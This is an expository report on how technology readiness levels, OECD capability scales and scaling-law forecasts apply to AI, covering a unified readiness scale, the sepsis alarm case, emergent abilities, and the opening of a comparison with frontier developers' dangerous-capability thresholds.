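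| Unified level | Evidence required | Nearest level in Lavin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principles formulated, no experiment yet | 0 |
| 2 | Exploratory experiments on sample or artificial data | 1 |
| 3 | Proof of principle on benchmarks or in simulation | 2 |
| 4 | Components working together in a controlled setting | 3 |
| 5 | Validation on real, representative data | 4 |
| 6 | Demonstration as part of a larger workflow | 5 |
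| 7 | Prototype working in the operational environment | 6–7 |
| 8 | Complete system, verified and, where required, certified | 8 |
| 9 | Sustained operation with monitoring and maintenance | 9 |

The assessor then looks for known defects in six areas: the specification of the use, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge, and the algorithm. Each area receives a cap of 9, 6 or 4. A cap of 9 has no effect, while 6 and 4 stand for increasingly serious defects. The final level is the lowest of all these numbers:

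level = min(E, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅, c₆, R)

Here E is the starting level and c₁ to c₆ are the six caps. R is 7 for a system in a regulated field, such as medicine, if its description mentions no official certificate. Otherwise R is 9. If a project has a working pilot (E = 7) but its developers admit that they may have no legal right to the data (a cap of 4), its level is 4, however good the pilot was.

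Several rules guide the judgements that go into the formula. Assessors count only results, not plans, and if they hesitate between two adjacent levels, they must choose the lower. A company that builds a product on a widely used pretrained model gets no credit for that model's record and has to show that its own product works. This is stricter than the European heritage rule for space equipment, which sometimes lets a proven part keep its level. A project also has to show that it has reached its level across the range of uses it claims, an idea taken from the Commission's charts of readiness against generality.

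However, an assessor may lower a cap only if the description states the defect. Vasquez and colleagues adopted this rule because their method works from written descriptions, and a language model tends to invent gaps without it. But the rule rewards developers who never looked for problems, or who found them and left them out of the description.

### A trial on ten theses

Vasquez and colleagues tried their scale on ten master's and doctoral theses from a Mexican research centre, using language models as raters. In three of the four methods, one model rated each thesis in a single step from a summary. The fourth method used the unified scale. Separate copies of the model assessed the evidence and each of the six areas, ordinary code applied the formula, and a final copy could lower the result but not raise it.

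| Method | Mean | Range | Most common level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRL, single step | 4.7 | 4–6 | 4 (five theses) |
| European Commission's TRL for AI, single step | 6.2 | 4–7 | 7 (six theses) |
| Unified scale, single step | 4.7 | 3–5 | 5 (eight theses) |
| Unified scale, separate judgements | 4.5 | 3–5 | 5 (six theses) |

Averages of levels need careful interpretation, so comparing the individual ratings is safer, and it leads to a similar conclusion. Nine of the ten theses got a higher level under the Commission's version than under the original TRL, and the tenth got the same level. In one case the model gave level 7, which means a prototype in real operation, to work that had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. The model's output described one object as thin evidence, but the level stayed at 7.

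Separating the judgements changed only two of the ten ratings on the unified scale, both from 5 to 4. One was for a thesis on detecting tomatoes, which stated that some classes were over-represented in its real test data. The model missed this statement when it judged everything at once, but quoted it when asked only about data quality. This modestly favours separating the judgements, though doing so took about six times as long.

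The trial can't show which ratings were right, because no experts had rated the theses. Vasquez and colleagues argue that student projects rarely get close to deployment, so levels of 7 are probably too high. That is plausible, but this argument would favour any method that gave low ratings. The theses also came from one institution, and the researchers used one language model and ran each method once. None of the theses described a product in wide use, so the trial didn't test the scale on a case like the sepsis alarm.

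### Would any of them have caught the sepsis alarm?

The unified formula would have lowered the alarm's rating because of a missing certificate rather than any flaw in its predictions. Suppose a description from early 2021 covered a product in use at hundreds of hospitals, with monitoring in place, but didn't mention a certificate. The starting level would be 9, and with no reported defects, all six caps would be 9 too. Because medicine is a regulated field and no certificate is mentioned, R would be 7, which would lower the final level to 7. A certificate would have restored the 9 without any change in the predictions. After the Michigan study came out, an assessor could have capped the alarm at 6 or 4 for its data, but by then hospitals could learn about the problem from the study itself.

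Lavin and colleagues' process would have had a better chance of catching the problem. A hospital could have run the alarm in shadow mode and compared its scores with patients' outcomes before any doctor saw an alert. Lavin and colleagues also warn that routine medical care can distort what a model learns, which is close to what happened here. Their monitoring after release would have been less useful, since it is designed to detect a decline and version 1 seems to have been weak from the start. A shadow test also helps only if the team chooses the right cut-off time for predictions. A team that included predictions made after the blood culture would have seen an AUC of about 0.87 and approved the alarm.

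Browne and Bailey's framework looks like the best safeguard of the three. Its justified-confidence gate requires evidence that the system does its intended job, and they want an independent team to judge that evidence because developers tend to be optimistic. Since the alarm was meant to give early warning, independent assessors would have had good reason to ask how well it performed before doctors acted. The data gate might have exposed the billing codes, and the human gate might have exposed the number of false alerts. But the framework sets no pass mark, so assessors in a hurry could have accepted Epic's AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from a very large set of patients.

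The decisive check took little work because the model had already scored every patient during normal care. For the 2024 study, the researchers only had to extract the scores and sort them by time. Any hospital using the alarm could have done much the same, but none was required to. A readiness review that made someone responsible for checking could have done more good than any refinement of the levels.

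That check was possible because everyone knew what the alarm was for. All three revised scales depend on knowing a system's purpose. Lavin and colleagues let a project begin as pure theory, but it must prove useful for a practical application at level 4. Browne and Bailey test a system against its intended function, and they limit their framework to narrow AI that performs specific tasks, explicitly excluding artificial general intelligence. On the unified scale, the lack of a defined target counts as a defect. An assessor could therefore cap an ability's level solely because the developer said it had never aimed for that ability, however well the ability worked.

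## The European Commission's readiness ratings of AI, 2020 to 2022

The European Commission's monitoring service, AI Watch, had already rated AI abilities that did not belong to any one product. It published technology readiness levels (TRLs) for 12 kinds of AI in December 2020 and for 16 kinds in 2022. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within months millions of people were using a general model. The raters had made their judgments before anyone knew this would happen, so their reports serve as a natural experiment on official readiness levels for AI.

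In *AI Watch*, Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020) set out the method and the first ratings. In the 2022 edition, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues revised those ratings and added four technologies: two kinds of robot, programs that generate images and sound, and large multimodal models, which handle several types of data such as text, pictures and speech.

### How the raters worked

The raters relied on scientific papers and evidence about products, and tested no systems themselves. They proposed levels for each technology, and a panel of about 15 specialists checked these against a written rubric. The rating became a range if the evidence was thin or the panel disagreed. Each rating was for the best system that any company or research team had as of 2020, because competitors copy digital technology quickly.

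Ten panel members and three of the nine authors worked at the Technical University of Valencia, and one person was both an author and a panel member. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that a larger group would have been more reliable, especially with a formal procedure for combining opinions.

Their main innovation was the generality level, meaning how wide a range of tasks and conditions a technology is expected to handle when its TRL is assigned. A robot vacuum cleaner that only has to roam the floor is at TRL 9. A robot that also has to pick up objects, put them back and clean vertical surfaces while people and pets move about is much less mature. A TRL therefore can't meaningfully be assigned to "cleaning robots" until someone specifies the range. The raters drew a chart for each technology, with generality along the bottom and TRL up the side.

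The charts also supported a criticism of research funders, including the Commission. A funder that demands a high TRL without mentioning generality encourages researchers to choose one narrow problem that suits their method and adjust the method until it works there. The project reaches its target, but the result may be useless for anything else.

### The ratings

The table lists the most demanding levels on five of the 2022 charts, along with two intermediate ones.

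| Technology | What the level requires | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Large multimodal models, middle level | Learning across non-linguistic tasks, inputs such as audio and video, and different environments | 3–5 |
| Large multimodal models, top level | Reasoning and common sense, including physics, causality and other people's mental states | 1–3 |
| Virtual assistants, top level | Open-ended topics and requests, with a model of the user and anticipation of needs | 1–3 |
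| Machine translation, second-highest level | High quality without human help, in restricted subject areas | 1–3 |
| Machine translation, top level | High quality without human help, in any subject area | 1 |
| Learning from demonstration, top level | Learning a task in any field from very few examples | 2 |
| Image and audio generation, top level | Creative content outside the range of the training data | 2–6 or 1–5 |

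The last row has two ranges because the report gives 2 to 6 in its text and 1 to 5 in the chart's caption. The easiest level was at TRL 9 for assistants, translation, demonstration and image generation. For the multimodal models, the easiest level covered only language tasks, and the raters considered its readiness high.

Some of these ratings were already too low when they were published. Others were reasonable at the time but soon went out of date, which is weaker evidence of poor judgement by the raters.

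### Too low from the start

The clearest mistake is the rating of TRL 2 for learning any task from a few examples. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wrote that they had found no evidence of anything beyond a formulated concept. But in 2020 OpenAI's researchers had shown that GPT-3 could take on many language tasks after seeing a handful of examples in its input, with no further training. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe this ability themselves in their chapter on multimodal models.

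In their defence, the Commission's raters wanted a system that could watch someone work in a sales office or a newsroom and then take over, while GPT-3 handled only text. But GPT-3 met their rubric's standard for TRL 3, which asks only for laboratory proof of separate elements that need not be integrated or representative.

The rating of TRL 1 to 3 for translation in restricted subject areas also looks too low. From the early 1980s until 2001, Canada's weather service translated its forecasts into French with a program called METEO, and human editors had to correct only a small part of the output. Two decades of daily use are hard to reconcile with that rating, although a strict rater could say that any correction disqualifies the program.

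The TRL 1 rating for translation in any subject area is harder to judge. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues called this level a "utopia" in the short or medium term and gave literary translation, with its metaphors and humour, as the obvious difficulty. They never said how good a translation had to be to count as high quality, so nobody can show that the rating was wrong or say when it stopped being right.

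A likely reason for the mistakes is that the raters assessed each technology separately and had specialists in that field check the result. GPT-3 could translate, hold a conversation and write computer code, so it was relevant to several charts, but the raters counted it mainly on the chart for models of its kind. Direct tests of GPT-3, which OpenAI had opened to outside developers in 2020, might have exposed the problem.

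### Reasonable, but soon out of date

For image generation, the raters' best evidence was DALL-E, which OpenAI had demonstrated in January 2021. It drew pictures from written descriptions, including odd combinations of objects, but the public could not use it, so a middling TRL was fair. Twenty months after that demonstration, in September 2022, OpenAI opened the much better DALL-E 2 to anyone who signed up. NASA's engine seal, by comparison, had taken six years to rise one level.

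The rating of 3 to 5 for multimodal learning was also fair, because models then dealt mostly with still images and a few standard vision tasks. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 most commercial frontier models could both take in and produce text, images and audio.

Reasoning took slightly longer. A rating of TRL 1 to 3 was reasonable in 2022, since language models often failed at problems with several steps. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Within a year, such models went from a recent development to "unremarkable tools used by millions daily", according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. As of late 2026, extended reasoning is standard in the leading general models.

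For virtual assistants, the top level required professional conversation on any topic, a grasp of irony and emotion, knowledge of the user's habits, and help that the user had not asked for. No product in 2020 came close to meeting these requirements. ChatGPT offered open-ended conversation in 2022, at first only in writing. In 2024 OpenAI added a memory for facts about the user and a voice that responded to the speaker's tone. In September 2025 it began offering some subscribers a daily briefing, which ChatGPT prepared overnight from their past conversations and, if they allowed it, their calendars. As of late 2026, paid assistants commonly provide this kind of unprompted help.

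But some parts of the definition were less mature. In ratings of AI finished in November 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) put the then-current version of ChatGPT at level 2 out of 5 for social interaction, citing its limited social perception. Because a system takes the level of its least mature part, a strict reviewer could have kept the top level of the assistants chart well below TRL 9 that month. Millions of people were using the other parts every day, so it would have been badly wrong to conclude from the low level that open-ended assistants were not yet usable.

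### Were general abilities out of reach?

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concluded that "high TRLs are still out of reach for more general capabilities". Part of this follows from how they built the charts. Ideally, each generality level includes all the tasks and conditions of the one before it. Write G₁, G₂ and G₃ for three such levels, from narrow to broad. Any system proven across G₃ is also proven across G₂ and G₁, so

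TRL(G₁) ≥ TRL(G₂) ≥ TRL(G₃).

A chart built this way can only be flat or slope downwards. The choice of levels makes a downward slope more likely. The raters based the levels on each technology's history and on what people hoped it would do next, so the last level tended to be something nobody had managed yet.

The charts could show the size of the drop in readiness. Language models were again an awkward case. Their lowest generality level, which the raters considered highly ready, already covered essays, summaries, translation, question answering and code. That is a broader range than the top level of some other charts. The charts have no common scale for generality, so the general conclusion depended on treating a very broad ability as the narrow end of its own chart.

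Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also used the charts to forecast. They expected faster progress where a chart was fairly flat, since the basic ideas were probably in place, and slower progress where it dropped steeply, since that suggested fundamental research was missing. They considered large multimodal models and image generation promising because their charts were flatter, and both advanced quickly. The chart for learning from demonstration fell from TRL 9 to TRL 2 in a single step, and they expected no early breakthrough. By 2025 the practical goal was much closer, as general models were filling in forms and operating ordinary office software, but users mostly told them what to do in words instead of demonstrating it.

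The assistants chart also dropped steeply, but there they made an exception and thought the top level might rise rapidly, because companies were investing heavily and assistants such as Siri and Alexa were already widely used. They were right about the speed, but the change came from OpenAI, which had no existing voice assistant.

They were also more cautious than their conclusion suggests. The report opens with a warning that people usually underestimate what AI can already do, and it later describes everyone as "terribly bad" at predicting which abilities will become real, even in the short term. They noted that language models did many tasks without being explicitly trained for them, and that a large company could turn a low-TRL technique into a working product in less than a year. They had most of the facts needed to doubt the low ratings, but no way to record that a single development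 could change several charts at once.

### One model, many charts

The charts fit a technology that improves in steps within its own field. The paper's example is robot vacuum cleaners. On this view, a modest, narrow product first reaches TRL 9 and attracts companies and customers, whose money then pays for research into more capable, general machines.

With general models the order was often reversed, and progress appeared at the broad end of the chart before spreading to the narrow end. What a model learns in its broad training is useful for many tasks. Translating a contract, for example, requires vocabulary, grammar and some knowledge of what contracts are for, which also help the model summarise the contract, answer questions about it or draft another. When the developer trains a better model, performance on all these tasks can improve together, including those that nobody at the company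 was working on. Other companies then build narrow products, such as a legal assistant, on the general model.

Burden and colleagues provide some evidence that abilities rise together. They scored models on four broad abilities: finding relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and logical and quantitative reasoning. They combined the scores using different averages. The arithmetic mean lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, while the harmonic mean penalises weakness heavily. A model with scores of 6, 6, 6 and 1 has an arithmetic mean of 4.75 but a harmonic mean of 2.67. For real models, the two means were close.

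| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci-002 (OpenAI's replacement for the original GPT-3) | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 |
| o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 | 1.56 |
| LLaMA-3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.09 |

The stronger models therefore did not excel at just one skill. This finding is limited because the four abilities are all intellectual and overlap considerably. Physical skills did not keep pace. The OECD's November 2024 ratings put AI at level 2 out of 5 for handling objects, and robots had trouble with objects that were fragile, oddly shaped or in unexpected places. The raters' pessimism about general-purpose robots proved more accurate than their pessimism about language and images. This evidence does not show whether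 an ability grows steadily or appears suddenly, which depends on how researchers measure it.

### From expert ratings to tests

Two of the four people behind this scoring method, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, also wrote both AI Watch reports. By 2025 they were working on how to identify "general-purpose" AI models. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply these models, which it defines partly by their "significant generality" and their competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's researchers asked outside experts how to decide which models qualify, and Burden and colleagues proposed measuring the model itself.

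Their method uses more than 16,000 questions from existing tests. A language model follows written rubrics to label each question with the level it requires of each ability. A long logic puzzle in simple words might require a high level of reasoning but little verbal skill. The researchers then measure how often the model being assessed succeeds at each level. Its score for an ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. When they score verbal skill at level 3, for instance, they leave out questions that require more than level 3 of any other ability, so that a failure at mathematics is not counted as a failure of verbal skill.

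This corrects several weaknesses of the earlier reports. It uses tests instead of opinions drawn from the literature, and the model no longer has to belong to one technology. The scores also help predict which new questions a model will answer correctly. Software that used similar question labels to do this typically reached an AUC (the measure used for the sepsis alarm) of at least 0.85.

The method still needs a threshold, which Burden and colleagues deliberately left to the authorities to choose. They describe 4.0 as a sensible middle option that would capture the models people intuitively regard as general, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their figures and would fail, while the much smaller DeepSeek model would pass. The 405-billion-parameter LLaMA would also fail, although a recital in the Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts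 of data in the usual way, should count as general. A threshold of 4.0 therefore seems to identify models that were strong for their time rather than models that are general.

The proposal does not use readiness levels. A model can be general without being mature, and a law about general-purpose models needs to identify the general ones. But Burden and colleagues point out that a model's abilities also depend on its surroundings. With web search or a calculator, a model can do things it could not do alone, so regulators must decide which tools to allow in the test. Assessing readiness raises a similar problem when a proven part goes into a new system.

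### The OECD's indicators

The OECD also rates ability instead of maturity. It compares AI with people on nine five-level scales, which its paper *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains in detail. Level 1 covers problems that AI has essentially solved, and level 5 matches the whole of the corresponding human ability. About 30 specialists in computing, psychology and testing helped develop the scales over five years, and another 25 reviewed them. The scales rely on test results where good tests existed and on expert judgement elsewhere.

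| Ability | Highest level reached by AI, November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Language | 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 |
| Creativity | 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2–3 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 |
| Vision | 3 |
| Manipulation of objects | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 |

These scales do not require anyone to have planned the ability or built it in stages, so they suit general models better than TRLs do. They can also show that a system's abilities are uneven. On problem solving, for example, the OECD found that language models could take in a problem described in everyday words, a level 3 skill, but could reliably solve only problems closer to level 1. Older programs that follow explicit logical rules reached level 2 because they were more dependable within their narrow fields.

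The OECD's ratings went out of date, as the Commission's had. When the OECD published them in June 2025, its team wrote in *From PISA to AI* that AI was "still well behind humans across all scales". But the team had left reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek's R1 for the next edition, planned for early 2026. Those models were the most likely to change the verdict on problem solving. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares the levels with what different occupations require to estimate how AI could affect work over the next five to ten years, so its estimate can be no more current than the ratings.

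The OECD also sets a stricter standard of success than Burden and colleagues do. A system reaches an OECD level only if it performs robustly and reliably, whereas Burden and colleagues credit a model with any level at which it succeeds half the time. The OECD's standard is more useful for a hospital or an airline, but someone who can check each answer and try again may get a lot of use out of a model that fails half the time.

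## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

The standard of success can determine whether a model counts as having an ability, and can affect whether that ability seems to grow steadily or appear all at once. This matters for technology readiness levels (TRLs) because reviewers can only assess intermediate stages if they exist. Much of the debate has been about arithmetic, which language models learned from general training on text.

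### The jump in arithmetic

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It plots published scores against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model. One test involved adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. GPT-3's score stayed close to zero while compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern, with the jump at 68 billion. Unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian produced similar curves.

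These examples fit all three senses of "emergent". Nobody had explicitly included the tasks in training, the scores jumped, and extending the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the rise.

A model's failure at one size could also mislead experts about what larger models can do. When GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, its developers suspected the network's design or its training objective and suggested a different kind of model. Google later beat chance by making a model of the same general kind much larger. But the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 were near chance, though each had more than twice as many parameters.

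### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from harsh scoring. The usual score for a sum is exact match, which gives full marks if every digit is right and otherwise none. Let p be the chance that a model gets any one digit right, and suppose that its errors are independent. The chance that an answer of L digits is completely right is then pᴸ, and the average number of wrong digits is L(1 − p). For ten-digit answers, this gives:

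| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

As models improve, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A short test exaggerates this contrast. A model with a 0.50 chance of getting each digit right gets about one answer in 1,000 fully right, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions.

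Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, so they tested their argument on GPT-3 models of four sizes. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the researchers scored the answers by exact match, performance on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they rescored the same answers by counting the changes needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. After they added more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance by exact match.

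They also examined BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the jumps that Wei had catalogued there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, which give credit only for an exact match or for picking the right multiple-choice option. When they replaced LaMDA's multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which takes account of the probability the model gives each option, the jumps disappeared.

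Finally, the researchers produced apparent jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. In small networks that compress and rebuild photographs, errors shrank steadily as network size increased. When the researchers counted only the images rebuilt to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

The image experiments prove that scoring can create a jump, but as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, they don't prove that it created every published one. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) went further and told readers not to worry about stumbling on human-level AI. It quoted Schaeffer as saying that if such AI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". Finding a smooth curve afterwards doesn't establish that. Wei and colleagues had already found that a more gradual measure improved in small models on six of their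 tasks, but it didn't let them predict where the ordinary score would start to rise sharply.

### When a near miss is worth nothing

Partial credit is often better for forecasting, but it can be the wrong score for judging danger. Some attacks on computer systems need a chain of steps, and an attacker who completes nine out of ten may gain nothing. If the digits in the table were steps in such an attack, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.99 per step would raise the attacker's overall success rate from about 10% to about 90%. The danger would jump even though the underlying skill had grown gradually. Something like this may explain the jump in exploit writing that came with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview.

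However, exact match is too harsh if a failed step doesn't end the attack. Suppose the attacker can see that a step has failed and try it up to three times. If each try has a 0.80 chance of success, the chance of completing a step is 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992, and the chance of completing all ten steps is about 0.92. An assessor therefore needs a score for each step, to anticipate abilities that may be coming, and a score for the whole task with realistic retries, to see what the model can do now.

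### Forecasting from smaller models

A score can improve smoothly on average and still be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve standard multiple-choice tests. On one test, they measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute. When the score was the log-probability that the model gave the right answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they compared that answer with the other options, as multiple-choice scoring does, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40% of questions.

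The difficulty comes from the wrong answers. A larger model may give the right answer twice the probability and still choose wrongly if the probability of a wrong answer rises even more. The Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps, did not restore the lost correlation.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved along a predictable curve. Scores on the rest were noisy, had no trend, changed direction, got worse with scale or jumped. The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. Scores on a test of common sense changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

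Researchers at Apple had more success. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a simple formula:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing where necessary, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Suppose that ten times the compute halves the left-hand side, which is the same as taking the square root of the accuracy. Successive tenfold increases would then raise accuracy from 0.4% to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. On a graph this could look like a sudden jump, although it follows from one smooth formula.

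They used the formula to predict scores on twelve benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any used to fit it. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on school mathematics problems. But they fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores varied too much. So the method can't predict when an ability will first rise above chance, which is what someone watching for a hazardous ability would most want to know.

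Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, can help predict when an ability will appear. It brings out the ability in models that are too weak to show it otherwise, and the effect depends on the number of examples. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in small models and used it to predict when larger models would gain the ability without fine-tuning. In some cases, they could do this using only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared.

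Another approach replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the records of public models. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), such a network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for standard S-shaped curves.

Longer extrapolations are riskier. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports success over one order of magnitude, but when the researchers made separate fits to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and extended them much further, small differences between samples led to large disagreements between the predictions. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on a coding test from models with a thousandth of the compute, but Krajewski and colleagues point out that individual problems did not always follow the average.

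Forecasts also depend on elicitation, the effort made to get a model's best performance in a test. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted the scores of AI agents, which use software tools over many steps. They estimated a model's general strength from its release date, then its benchmark score from that strength. When they tried the method on past results from other benchmarks, its typical error was about 9.5 percentage points.

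Differences in elicitation were larger. One Claude model solved about 33% of a set of software repairs with simple tools and 62% with the best public set-up. The forecasts for January 2026 on the same benchmark were 54% with simple tools and 87% with strong elicitation. On a benchmark of hacking challenges they were only 55% and 66%, which Pimpale and colleagues attribute to the small effort that had gone into raising scores there. The forecast for hacking may therefore have been too low.

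### Luck in training

Most scaling graphs show one training run per model size. But training starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same data and design can end differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 runs at each size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer sums and one that had not. The share of successful runs rose fairly gradually as the models grew, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Anyone who trained a single model at each size could easily have seen a sudden jump in ability.

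Harsh scoring does not fully explain this result, because the runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. They found a similar split when they reset the final layers of a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times. Only some runs relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format. A model three times as large relearned this consistently.

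Abilities can also appear suddenly during a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Every run at the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. When a model did learn the task, the probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next.

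The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it uses for its next prediction. When the researchers put the later copy's patterns into the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained most of the improvement. The jump therefore reflected a real change inside the model. It was also somewhat predictable, because larger models learned the task earlier on average.

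All these models were tiny by current standards, and the tasks were simple. Nobody can afford to train a leading model 200 times, so it is hard to know how much luck matters at that scale. If luck does matter, a forecast should include both the probability that a training run produces the ability and the model's likely score if it does.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Most of this forecasting work concerns the first phase of training, in which models learn to predict text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards good answers.

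Progress during reinforcement learning can also be predictable. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (one GPU-hour is one hour's use of one processor), and it closely predicted the model's scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. However, the test problems came from the same mathematics collection as the training problems. Different training methods also levelled off at different scores. For example, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A forecast for one company's method may therefore be wrong for another's.

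Abilities outside the training subject seem harder to forecast. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families on the same mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. They also forecast the Qwen model's scores at up to nearly twice the compute used to fit the forecasts, which were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. Two models are limited evidence, but the study compares the trained subject with others, which is the comparison that matters for side-effect abilities.

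The number of tries allowed can affect a model's score as much as training does. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model solved 3.8% of problems in a puzzle called BoxNet on the first try and 34% within 1,024 tries. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised these figures to 9.9% and 51%. On mathematics tests, the same training often raised the first-try score but lowered the score over many tries, so assessors who allowed different numbers of tries could disagree about whether the model had improved.

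The score with many tries may be more relevant for someone who can check answers automatically, as an attacker often can. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to cover repeated attempts on a coding test and predicted success rates with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. Forecasters can therefore account for extra computation at the time of use, at least on a test with clear right answers. Pimpale and colleagues did not account for it, and warned that their forecasts might be too low as a result.

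### Unplanned but gradual

GPT-3's arithmetic was unplanned, but its scores improved gradually when researchers gave credit for partly correct answers. A reviewer could have followed its progress from a few correct digits to short sums and then long ones, but would first have needed a reason to test arithmetic. Every forecasting method here starts from a chosen task. Apple's formula needs earlier scores, and fine-tuning needs examples. If nobody has thought of an ability, forecasters don't know which scores or examples to collect. The assumption of a specified function therefore fails even when an ability improves smoothly, because smooth improvement doesn't mean the developers planned it.

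Whether abilities improve gradually or suddenly matters for the assumption that technology develops in testable stages. The rescored arithmetic supports that assumption, but the split between training runs and the sudden changes within a run count against it, at least for small models. Reviewers also need to predict new abilities so that they know when to look again. Apple's results suggest that they can sometimes predict the next model's performance on a familiar test, but the irregular tasks and the side effects of mathematics training suggest that they often can't.

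Reviewers could adapt a TRL assessment to a gradual ability by scoring each step of the task and testing more often. They still couldn't safely treat a score of zero on the complete task as a sign that the ability is years away, because a model that gets half the steps right would usually score zero too.

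## Dangerous-capability thresholds compared with readiness levels

A model that scores zero on a complete cyberattack may still be close to carrying one out. Under the rules for technology readiness levels (TRLs), a reviewer can simply record that nobody has demonstrated the ability. But the company that trained the model has to decide whether to release it, and other people will bear the harm if the test was too weak. AI developers use dangerous-capability thresholds to make this decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first to adopt them, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI-testing non-profit METR, lists policies from twelve companies.

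### From a possible harm to a safeguard

To set a threshold, a developer starts with a harm and works back to the ability a model would need to cause it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this in roughly six steps.

1. Describe how the harm could come about. OpenAI considers only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In one scenario, an attacker uses a model to break into military or industrial systems.
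2. Name the ability that would make this possible. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
3. Choose tests that give warning. Each automated test has a score, fixed in advance, which indicates that the model may have reached the threshold. Slower checks, such as trials by experts, then confirm or correct the result.
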